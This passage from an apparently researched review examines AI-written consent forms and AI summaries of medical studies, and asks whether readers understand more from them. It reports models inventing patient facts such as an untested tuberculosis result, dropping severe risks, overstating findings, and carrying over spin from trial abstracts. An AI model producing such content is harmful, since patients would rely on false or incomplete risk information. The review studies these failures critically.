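The invented content consisted mainly of medically plausible guesses that the AI presented as facts about the patient. Some of these could hide a risk. Suppose a form stated that a patient had tested negative for tuberculosis when the record contained no such test. Some drugs of this type can reactivate a dormant tuberculosis infection, so the patient would wrongly believe that a severe complication had been ruled out. The invented sentence would make the form look more complete and personal, and it would not change the omission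 count.

Although the three rheumatologists had the case records, they gave both sets of texts a median of 4 for fidelity to them. Only in the statement-by-statement check did it emerge that more than a quarter of the AI texts contained invented information. Specialists can evidently miss serious faults when they give general scores, and the Korean study relied on scores of that kind. Its specialists could have overlooked lost details as easily as marked the rewrites down for their style.

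The AI texts were also harder to read. They scored 7.87 on a Chinese readability scale that ends at 8, compared with 7.10 for the doctors' texts, and both scores correspond to senior secondary school or above. The model had to cover a fixed set of topics, whereas ChatGPT-4o in the Korean study had to write for a 12-year-old. These different instructions may explain part of the conflict between the two studies.

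### What a checklist counts

Which consent form scores higher can depend on how a study scores them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality* (Ryu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' forms for seven operations with forms written by ChatGPT-3.5. The society's forms averaged 5,257 words and ChatGPT's 959. Two of the paper's authors scored both sets on a 13-point checklist. The society's forms averaged 65% and ChatGPT's 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The society's forms scored higher for three operations and ChatGPT's for four.

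A form can lose four-fifths of its length without doing worse on this checklist, even if it leaves out serious risks. The paper prints the risk sections of two forms for breast reconstruction with a tissue expander (a temporary implant that stretches the skin). The forms scored one point apart, but their risk sections differ greatly. The society warns that the tissue over the expander can die, that the device can push out through the skin, and that the scarring can be permanent. ChatGPT wrote that the skin "could become thin" and the expander might move. The society also tells patients not to have an MRI scan while the expander is in place, because the scanner's magnet can move or heat it. ChatGPT's list of risks does not include this.

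ChatGPT wrote a typical consent form without seeing the society's form, so it did not delete these warnings. Typical forms mention the common problems in mild terms. The checklist gave credit for describing the likelihood of any one risk in words, which all 14 forms did. None of them, including the society's, gave a number for any risk specific to the operation, so an AI model that rewrote the society's forms faithfully would have had no numerical probabilities for those risks to include.

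Ali and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five new forms for specific operations, including a heart bypass and the placement of electrodes in the brain. The forms averaged 414 words. Three of the authors scored every form 20 out of 20 on the checklist, and specialist surgeons asked for no changes. When every text gets the top score, the checklist cannot show which of two adequate forms describes the worst outcome better.

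Some checklists reward removing information about risk. Shi and colleagues used an 18-item checklist for readability and ease of understanding, and one item gives a point to texts that don't make readers compare numerical probabilities. This is meant to spare readers arithmetic, but a writer could earn the point by deleting "5 in 1,000 with the drug and 1 in 1,000 without it". Another item requires only a description or list of possible risks. The researchers also built the checklist into the model's instructions, so the model's high score partly shows that it could follow them.

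### Newer models

Both studies of rewritten surgical consent forms used models that have since been replaced, and even Ryu's comparison, published in July 2026, tested GPT-3.5. *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In August and September 2025, GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrote 33 consent forms for psychological counselling, 32 from Chinese universities and one a template from a professional body. Five experts scored the content out of 100 without knowing the source of each version. The originals averaged 45.3, GPT-5's versions 52.5 and Grok-4's 55.5.

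This is the reverse of the Korean result, and the instructions explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues told the models to preserve the key information and add to it. The originals were often incomplete and scored less than half of the available points. Grok-4's versions tended to be longer than the originals. A model that is allowed to add information can easily improve on a poor form's score, as ChatGPT did in the comparison with the San Francisco surgeons.

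The scoring covered 20 topics, including confidentiality, fees and crisis procedures, and gave extra points for concrete details and clear procedures. It did not measure whether the added details were true of the university. A form that names a 24-hour crisis line scores well even if the university doesn't run one, and a student who relied on that line in an emergency could be seriously harmed. The Beijing results suggest that false details are a realistic worry even with a 2026 model.

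The study also provides little evidence about medical risk, because counselling carries few risks comparable to a 1% chance of death. Newer models may well keep more of a surgical form's information about the severity and probability of risks than ChatGPT-4o did. Repeating the Korean experiment with current models would cost little, and checking whether the rewrites kept each complication's likelihood, severity and treatment would avoid relying on general impressions.

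### What patients understood

Doctors, lawyers and researchers did nearly all the judging in these studies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the surgical literature up to the end of July 2026 and found that the direct evidence on AI and consent consisted of simulations and document analyses. None of the document studies they discuss showed that patients understood more, decided better or were safer.

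Dababneh and colleagues searched all medical specialties up to February 2025 and found ten studies of AI-written consent documents. The outcomes they list are qualities of the text, chiefly accuracy, completeness and readability, so neither review includes a study that tested whether patients understood the risks after reading an AI-written form. The Beijing researchers did not show their AI texts to patients either.

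A few studies asked readers for their impressions. Luo and colleagues had ten student volunteers rate how clear and trustworthy the counselling forms seemed, and the rewrites scored higher. In a survey described in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, more than 80% of participants said they understood more after reading GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials. But readers have no reason to rate a form lower for leaving out permanent scarring if they don't know the original mentioned it.

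Experts' impressions are also an imperfect measure. Koliou and colleagues describe a 2026 survey in which 21 surgeons and residents rated ChatGPT's consent texts for four common operations. Average agreement that the texts were acceptable was about 95%, but the raters often disagreed with one another and pointed to missing nuance. In *Large Language Models in Informed Consent*, a 2026 review in *NEJM AI*, Bierer, Baker and colleagues name omission, invented content and demographic bias among the main ways these tools fail.

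Only one trial in these reviews clearly measured understanding of risk, and it tested a conversation with an AI. Dababneh and colleagues report that researchers in Turkey compared patients who could ask GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, with patients whose doctor explained it in the usual way. The patients with GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better and were about equally satisfied. Because they could ask about whatever worried them, the result may not carry over to a fixed text that a patient reads alone.

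## Do AI summaries of research overstate the benefits?

The benefits and risks listed on a consent form come from published studies, which many people now ask AI models to summarise. Two faults could make these summaries too favourable. Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports, such as saying that a drug "works" when the trial lasted six months and included only teenagers. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results show. It usually starts with the researchers, so an AI summary may only be repeating it. Experiments have found both faults in AI summaries, but also changes that make good news sound worse, which a simple bias towards optimism would not explain.

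### Conclusions broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most summarized one of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals. The other 600 summarized full medical articles.

Two researchers looked in every text for three kinds of broad conclusion: a claim about a whole category with no number or word such as "some" ("parental warmth is protective"), a result stated in the present tense, and a recommendation to act. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and its source did not. They compared each summary only with its source, so a broad claim counted as an error even if other research supported it.

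In one case, the source concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Its summary left out the doses, the duration and the placebo comparison, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

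The table gives the share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contain a broad conclusion. A dash marks a combination that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
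| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 51% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 exceeded the abstracts by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the request. The paper's abstract gives that range alongside the request for accuracy, but the 26 is DeepSeek's result with the simple request. When told not to introduce any inaccuracies, the three models exceeded the abstracts by 60 to 73 points. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and did better with the instruction.

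Newer models from the same company usually did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That reason is hard to accept for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries drew a broad conclusion in 22 cases where the abstract had none and dropped one in only 2. A split that uneven would almost never occur by chance.

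About 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained generalisations, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times the share. The paper's statement that LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times as likely to generalise is easy to misread, because 39 is a ratio of odds.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarise new studies for other experts. The expert summaries drew broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. The models might have looked better next to university press releases, because press offices have reasons to hype their universities' findings.

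The headline rate of overgeneralisation is close to a count of summaries that changed "was" to "is", because broad conclusions are nearly always in the present tense. The paper breaks down the results by type for the four older models, and in all eight sets of results, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. In one example, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", a difference that would change few patients' choices.

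Still, this kind of wording affects readers. In Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), *Generics in science communication*, 192 lay people and 240 people with graduate degrees rated one-sentence findings such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Lay people thought these unqualified claims applied to more people than most scientists did, and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. Lay readers are therefore less likely than most scientists to supply a qualifier that an AI summary leaves out.

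Peters and Chin-Yee propose five fixes:

- Lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower.
- Avoid asking for accuracy in general terms.
- Use Claude or older models.
- Have developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense.
- Test new models for overgeneralisation.

Telling a model to use the past tense would almost guarantee a better score, but a summary saying that dulaglutide "was effective and safe" would still omit the doses and the 26-week period.

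AI summaries score better in other studies, partly because those studies rate accuracy more broadly. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* (2025), two raters scored 204 lay summaries for factual accuracy. One gave top marks to 71% of the original summaries and 82% of ChatGPT-4's, and the other to 62% and 79%. A summary can score high for accuracy and still apply a finding to too many people. Overstatement was also the typical error in *ScientistCrew* (2026), in which people checked two research papers written by a team of AI agents. They found no errors in 260 numbers, but 3 of the 86 claims were wrong, typically because they went beyond what the study had tested.

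### Spin in cancer trials

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the source itself is misleading. It used 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of a cancer treatment, each from a trial that had failed to show a significant benefit on its main measure. For an earlier study, researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin, at nearly the same length, and replaced the treatments' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B".

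In one trial, the cancer typically took 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with the comparator, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .43). The spun abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective", while the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective". The neutral version also reported that 35.4% of patients on treatment A had died, against 33.5% on the comparator. The spun abstract omitted these rates, so no summary of it could have included them without inventing them.

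Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models scored the spun abstracts 3.38 points higher than the neutral ones. Cancer specialists who answered the same question in the earlier study scored the spun abstracts only 0.71 points higher. Even the models that were good at spotting spin rated the spun abstracts higher.

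Each model then rewrote every abstract for a fifth-grader (about age ten) in at most 300 tokens (about 225 words). Three AI judges read the rewrites and answered the same question. The table shows how many points higher they scored the treatment when the rewrite came from a spun abstract rather than a neutral one. The last column comes from a second test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

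| Judge | 30 cancer trials | 150 other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.47 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.59 | 1.69 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.32 | 1.70 |

The models clearly preserved the spin in the original abstracts when they rewrote them, but they did not clearly add to it, since the score gaps for the rewrites closely match those for the originals. How much difference the spin would make to a patient is unclear, because the scores depended much more on which model judged the rewrites than on which of the 22 models wrote them. The judges were also overly sensitive to spin when they read the original abstracts.

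Yun and colleagues did not test lay readers. Patients might react as mildly as the specialists did. They might also react more strongly, because a specialist can see P = .43 and discount the conclusion. A version written for ten-year-olds will probably leave out the P value and keep the conclusion.

Two fixes reduced the effect of spin on the models' own ratings. Telling a model whether an abstract contained spin cut the average gap from 3.38 to 1.94 points. Asking it to judge this itself and then rate the treatment in the same request cut the gap to 1.14. In the second test, giving models the right answer cut the gap from 1.99 to 1.05, but giving them their own earlier verdicts did not help. Even a faithful summary of a spun abstract repeats the spin, and it is uncertain whether either fix would give patients a fairer one, because Yun and colleagues did not try them on the plain-language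 rewrites.

### Flattening

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarising 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini classed each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the four models, the class changed in 21.86% of cases. This figure counts changes in any direction, so it doesn't show whether the summaries were more positive than the sources.

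| Change from source to summary | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| Positive to negative | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Negative to positive | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Any change | 20.0% | 23.8% |

Summaries of reviews were more negative than the source in 12% of cases and more positive in 8%. Summaries of interviews were more negative in 10% and more positive in 14%. Optimism cannot explain both results. Flattening, or drift towards a neutral tone, explains the reviews well, since about three-quarters of the changes in tone there ended in neutral. It only partly explains the interviews, because many neutral interviews produced negative summaries. The models may have cut the pleasantries and kept the bad news.

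Some of these changes may not be distortions. In the example from Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complains about its storage, and returns it. GPT-4o-mini classed the review as neutral and GPT-3.5's summary as negative. The summary says that the reviewer enjoyed some features but is returning the tablet, which seems fair. GPT-4o-mini will also have made classification mistakes, and each one looks like a change of tone. The four models that wrote the summaries, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, are now old.

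Newer studies of other kinds of writing also find flattening. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that news summaries by nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended towards the political centre, though Grok 4's did so least. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of an AI model led to nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. But when the researchers had models edit students' essays, the models roughly doubled the number of positive and negative emotional words. AI use can therefore make a text's argument more neutral and its language more emotional.

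Flattening is a particular problem for a consequence summary because a warning of disaster is negative. A neutral summary might turn "the dam could fail and destroy the lower town" into "the report discusses dam safety". Flattening would also weaken a strong case for the project, but the two losses may not cancel out, because the certain $10 million in the invented town is easier to state in neutral words than the worst case.

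Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries relied heavily on the opening of the source. They split each source into thirds and counted the summaries that were clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle. The rate was low, at 5.94%, for sources of up to 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words).

Researchers tried 18 fixes, which tended to improve one thing and worsen another. With Llama-3-8B on product reviews, 7.0% of summaries originally relied heavily on the opening of the text. Summarising each third separately covered the source better but raised that figure to 15.1%. Instructing the model not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment raised it to 22.9%. Making the model less likely to choose negative words gave the lowest rate of tone changes, 13.6% compared with 14.5% originally. That fix would work very badly for summaries of consequences, which need words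 such as "death" and "failure".

### Have the models of 2026 improved?

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on the models of 2026. The closest study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured whether models change how certain a claim sounds. The models rewrote single sentences, either turning scientific findings into newspaper copy or paraphrasing findings from chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did. The table shows how often the largest models from three companies changed the level of certainty.

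| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | X-ray reports: more certain | X-ray reports: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

AI summaries still misstate how certain findings are, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same company. Whether they add or remove certainty varies by model and task. GPT-5.4 made claims in the science news less certain twice as often as it made them more certain. Added certainty can also make a result sound worse. One small model rewrote an X-ray finding that might point to lung disease as one caused by lung disease, which would frighten a patient and could lead to unnecessary treatment.

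Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller models on 500 whole abstracts. The models made 11 to 23% of claims more certain, 3 to 11 times as many as they made less certain. These rates can't be compared directly with Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier 26 to 73%, which counts whole summaries rather than claims. If each summary made five claims, and each claim had an independent 20% chance of being inflated, about two-thirds of summaries would contain at least one inflated claim. The two results are therefore compatible with no improvement.

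The studies disagree about the remedies. Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero made the distortion worse, but specific instructions helped. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty cut the share of distorted news sentences from 64% to 42%, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's vaguer request to avoid inaccuracies backfired. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so lowering the temperature may reduce one fault and increase the other.

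Repeated rewriting can make overstatement worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of X-ray sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. A resident who reads an AI summary of a news story about a press release is also several rewrites away from the study.

Research on AI also overgeneralises. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating AI draw a conclusion about AI as a whole from the particular model tested. Such conclusions can mislead because models can differ widely. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, one model drew broad conclusions in 24% of its summaries and another in 93%, given the same abstracts and the same instruction.

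### How a summary could lose the worst case

These experiments measured scope, tone and certainty. None tested whether an unlikely, severe outcome reported in a source also appeared in its summary, so they can only suggest why summaries omit such outcomes.

Length limits may explain some of the overstatement, but they can't explain all of it. In the experiment described earlier, financial summaries cut to 4% of the original length lost caveats disproportionately. However, Belem and colleagues compared rewrites of matching length and still found extra certainty, and the Korean consent form whose risk section suffered most had lost only 17% of its words. The idea that a longer limit would bring the worst case back is conjecture, since a model might use the extra words to say more about the benefits.

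The worst case may also appear only once, deep in a long source. Alessa and colleagues found that models slightly favored the opening of short texts, and they cite earlier research in which models answered questions less accurately when the answer lay in the middle of a long input. Neither result is about a catastrophe mentioned once in an appendix. A model might well treat a topic that fills forty pages as more important than one that fills a sentence, but this is a guess. It could be tested by varying where the town's 1% sentence appears in the technical report and how many times it is repeated.

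There is more direct evidence that writing for a lower reading level removes qualifiers. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three models to summarize 1,200 clinical documents for clinicians and rewrite them in plain language for patients. They then looked for each finding in the output and checked whether phrases such as "possible pneumonia" were still as uncertain.

| Model | Findings kept: clinicians | Findings kept: patients | Certainty preserved: clinicians | Certainty preserved: patients |
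|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 33% | 43% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 47% | 46% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 48% | 44% | 38% |

The certainty columns cover only the findings that the summaries included. All three models gave patients fewer findings and fewer accurate qualifiers than they gave clinicians, even though only the clinicians' version was supposed to be condensed. When the models changed the level of certainty, they nearly always removed the doubt altogether.

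The comparison exaggerates the loss in the rewrites for patients, because the researchers' software looked for medical terms and could miss a finding that the model had put into everyday words. The two tasks also differed in more than reading level. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty improved the summaries for clinicians more than the rewrites for patients, which still conveyed the right level of certainty less than half the time. The evidence suggests that models drop "possible" and "may", but it does not show that they leave out a rare death or a dam failure for the same reason.

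Of the explanations for overstated benefits, bias in the source has the strongest experimental support. When Yun and colleagues changed only the spin in the abstract, the plain-language version changed with it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manual audits have found spin in 47 to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. *Less is More* (2026) notes that abstracts can also report harms incompletely. Developers often train summarisers using abstracts as model answers, so a summariser could plausibly learn to omit harms even when its source describes them in full, though none of these studies tested this.

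The papers being summarised may also contain less cautious wording than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" appeared 22.8% less often in machine-learning abstracts after AI writing tools arrived. If AI tools caused the change, AI may be removing expressions of doubt both when a paper is written and when it is summarised.

The last possible explanation is that models are trained on people's ratings. Peters and Chin-Yee think people may rate confident, widely applicable answers more highly than hedged ones, so that training on those ratings teaches models to generalise. In support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, generalised less than other new models, but one model is very little evidence. Belem and colleagues describe 2024 research in which models came to prefer confident wording after such training, though the task was answering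 questions, not summarising. Belem and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that models sound more certain about claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful link.

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on human preferences and report that the variation in the summaries' emotional tone fell by 30 to 40%. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs also found the trained models' summaries more neutral. However, the training includes a penalty that holds a model close to the way it wrote beforehand, and a stronger penalty flattened the summaries more when it should have preserved more of the original tone. Until someone explains or repeats that result, the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that training on human preferences causes flattening.

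This explanation is still a conjecture when applied to rare, severe outcomes, but it is a reasonable one. Readers who have not seen the source cannot penalise a summary for omitting such an outcome, and they may well mark down a summary that mentions one for being long or alarming.

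## Do readers of AI summaries understand more and choose better?

Readers may learn more from a summary than from a document they would not have understood, even if they cannot see what the summary left out. Testing this requires readers, but most of the studies described so far tested only texts. Studies that did recruit readers measured different outcomes: whether people liked the summary, how much they remembered, how many questions they could answer and, very occasionally, what they would choose. The results often disagree, and there is less evidence on the outcomes closest to a real choice.

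### What readers like

Readers generally rate AI summaries at least as highly as human ones. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared GPT-4o's summaries of 18 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies, with those the reviews' own authors had published. Thirteen people scored the texts out of 10 without knowing who had written them. The median readability score was 10 for GPT-4o's summaries and 8 for the human ones. Raters thought the text good enough to publish in 64% of assessments of GPT-4o's summaries and 36% of assessments of the human ones.

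Two of the paper's authors, who belong to a Cochrane editorial group, made half of the 144 assessments. Eleven laypeople, recruited through personal networks and social media, made the rest. The human summaries were also a fairly weak comparison. The two editors found an adequate account of the limits of the evidence in only 13 of their 36 assessments of the human summaries, compared with 23 of 36 for GPT-4o's. A better account of those limits would help a patient decide how far to trust a result. But nobody asked the laypeople questions about the content, so the trial cannot show whether they understood it.

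Ratings also dominate the research on radiology. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review of work up to November 2025, found 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports but only 387 lay readers, and its main outcomes were ratings and readability scores. Some studies have no lay readers. *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* classed 79% of the AI summaries as high quality when the model had detailed instructions, compared with 5% of the originals. Two clinical experts rated accuracy, and the rest of the classification depended on a readability formula and the word count, which was wrong for most of the originals.

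Trust is an equally poor guide, at least among experts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with training in machine learning three versions of research abstracts: human-written, AI-written, and human-written with AI editing. Readers asked to guess the version were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance, and recognised only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts. Readers who were told the version trusted the human-written and AI-edited abstracts more than the guessers did. Trust in the fully AI-written abstracts was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.51 and 0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI-written abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. If experts cannot recognise its abstracts in their own field, patients are unlikely to know when to be suspicious of a consent summary.

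### What readers remember and understand

Readers can rate two summaries alike yet learn more from one of them. Guo and colleagues paid 150 American crowd workers without medical training to read summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. Each abstract had one summary written by a person and six by GPT-4. Four of the GPT-4 summaries each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one had no special goal. No reader saw more than one version of the same abstract.

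Readers rated the seven versions similarly. The only significant difference was that the version stressing informativeness scored lower than the human one for useful background. Readers then answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and findings, and got significantly more right after reading the human summaries. When they wrote down what they remembered without seeing the text, there was no significant difference, although the paper's discussion section reports that recall was also better with the human versions.

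Readability formulas were misleading. They scored all six AI versions as easier than the human summaries, but readers gave the lowest marks for simplicity to the version that GPT-4 had written to be simple. Guo and colleagues also checked ten automatic scores against readers' answers. Only QAEval, which tests whether a program can answer questions from the summary, significantly predicted comprehension.

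Some caution is warranted because another AI model, Llama 3, wrote the multiple-choice questions, and the method description doesn't specify which text it used. If it used the human summaries, those summaries were sure to contain the answers. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Careless crowd workers are less of a worry, because random answers would hide a difference between the versions more often than create one.

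Only 21% of self-described experts answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of readers who had never encountered the topic. The experts also tended to spend less time on the task. They may have skimmed, or they may have been workers who clicked "expert" without much thought. A councillor who has dealt with many dam projects could also skim a summary of the next one.

### Records written for doctors

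AI rewrites compare much more favorably with documents that weren't written for patients. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* compared original medical records with versions simplified by ChatGPT. The table shows the share of comprehension questions readers answered correctly.

| Document | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical reports | 75.2% | 92.9% |
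| Discharge summaries | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| CT reports | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| MRI reports | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Pathology reports | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| All documents | 62.2% | 82.2% |

The gain for pathology reports was small enough to be chance (P = .07), but the others were not.

A larger trial of discharge notes, by Kumar and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a physician-run news service, each participant read four notes, two of them translated into plain language by GPT-4. The translations raised scores on a four-question test by 1.2 points, or 30 percentage points if each question was worth one point. Black and Hispanic participants and people with less health knowledge gained the most.

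Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. The average could understate the benefit, because the people who gained most were the most likely to leave, or overstate it, if those who stayed were unusually patient readers. The researchers chose the prompts that produced the most readable translations, so the result is probably close to the best that GPT-4 could do.

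These gains are compatible with GPT-4's poor result in Guo and colleagues' experiment, which compared its writing with that of people writing for the public. The gains here came from comparing it with the writing of doctors addressing other doctors. The Joliet students showed in the 1990s that an edited text can teach lay readers far more than the original, whoever edits it. Most patients will never receive a human-written plain version of their discharge note, so the original is the fairer comparison for them. For a council whose consultant would otherwise write a careful summary, the relevant comparison is that summary.

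Simplified texts can improve understanding on average even if a few contain serious mistakes. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) enrolled 200 cancer patients who had undergone CT scans to check on their disease. Half received the standard report, and half a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B and reviewed by a radiologist. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025), the median reading time was two minutes for the simplified version and seven for the standard report. Patients with the simplified version also reported much better comprehension, with an odds ratio of 13.28. If 30% of patients with the standard report rated their comprehension highly, that ratio would mean about 85% did so with the simplified version. However, patients knew which kind of report they had, and the trial didn't test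 their understanding.

The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. Severe errors and severe omissions apparently each affected 4% of the reports. The review of 38 studies found a similar overall error rate of 7.2%, but a rate of only 0.9% for clinically significant errors, based on two studies. The difference may come from how strictly each team defined a serious error.

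Whether a 4% rate of severe omissions is acceptable depends on how many patients miss the same facts in the standard report. Suppose an unchecked AI version fails to say in 4% of cases that a patient's cancer has spread, and makes it clear in the rest. It would leave far fewer patients uninformed if 20% miss the spread in the standard report, but more if only 2% do. The trial measured the omissions but not how many patients missed a serious finding.

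### Summaries built from a reader's own questions

A hospital could not afford to have people write a different summary for each reader, but an AI model can do this. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such summaries in *RELAY* with 50 American adults without medical training. Each participant first read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read an AI summary based on that conversation. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, but it is the most recent model in any of these comprehension studies.

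The average comprehension score was 9.03 out of 12 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13. Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, such as clear explanation and coherence. These ratings were unrelated to comprehension, with correlations of 0.08 at most, whereas Guo and colleagues had found a weak link.

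The gain is hard to attribute to personalisation. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped, although scores did not rise steadily within either half. The readers had also discussed each study with a chatbot before reading the AI summary, and may have learned some of the answers from it.

A more serious problem is that Chan and colleagues gave the AI model the test questions in its instructions, which they print in an appendix. The model had to write a summary from which a careful reader could work out every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. The experts who wrote the Cochrane summaries had no such help. An improvement of 0.8 points out of 12 under those conditions is weak evidence that personalised summaries would help patients who are not taking a test.

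Chan and colleagues warn that personalising summaries can introduce invented content and reinforce readers' biases. To test for bias, they had GPT-5.2 judge whether each summary introduced or amplified biased framing of protected groups, such as ethnic minorities. They did not measure whether a summary confirmed what a reader already hoped about a treatment. GPT-5.2 found no biased framing in any summary by GPT-4o or by GPT-5.2 itself. The highest rate was 6.5%, for a small open model that had received the reader's details as a first-person life story. That figure is rough, because the judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

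The evidence of unsupported content is stronger. When GPT-5.2 received readers' details, the explanations it added were less well supported by medical sources, scoring 0.51 instead of 0.64, where 1 means full support. The researchers checked each explanation against only five excerpts from the medical literature, so some of the unsupported statements were probably true. Personalisation had little effect on the accuracy of statements that restated the abstract, which scored 0.95, compared with 0.98 without readers' details.

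None of these measures would detect a harm that the summary omits. They check whether the summary's statements are true and fair, whether it suits the reader's style and reading level, and whether it answers the reader's questions. A patient who does not know that a drug can cause liver failure will not ask about it. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, readers sent about 3.5 messages on each study, and the personalised summaries averaged 285 words. If each message led to 30 words of explanation, the answers would take up more than a third of the summary. The instructions also kept each summary to about as many sentences as the abstract, so the explanations had to replace other content. The instructions protected information about harms only where a test question happened to cover it.

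Three of the readers whose scores fell show how this might happen:

- One asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, and then missed questions about treatment outcomes and adverse events.
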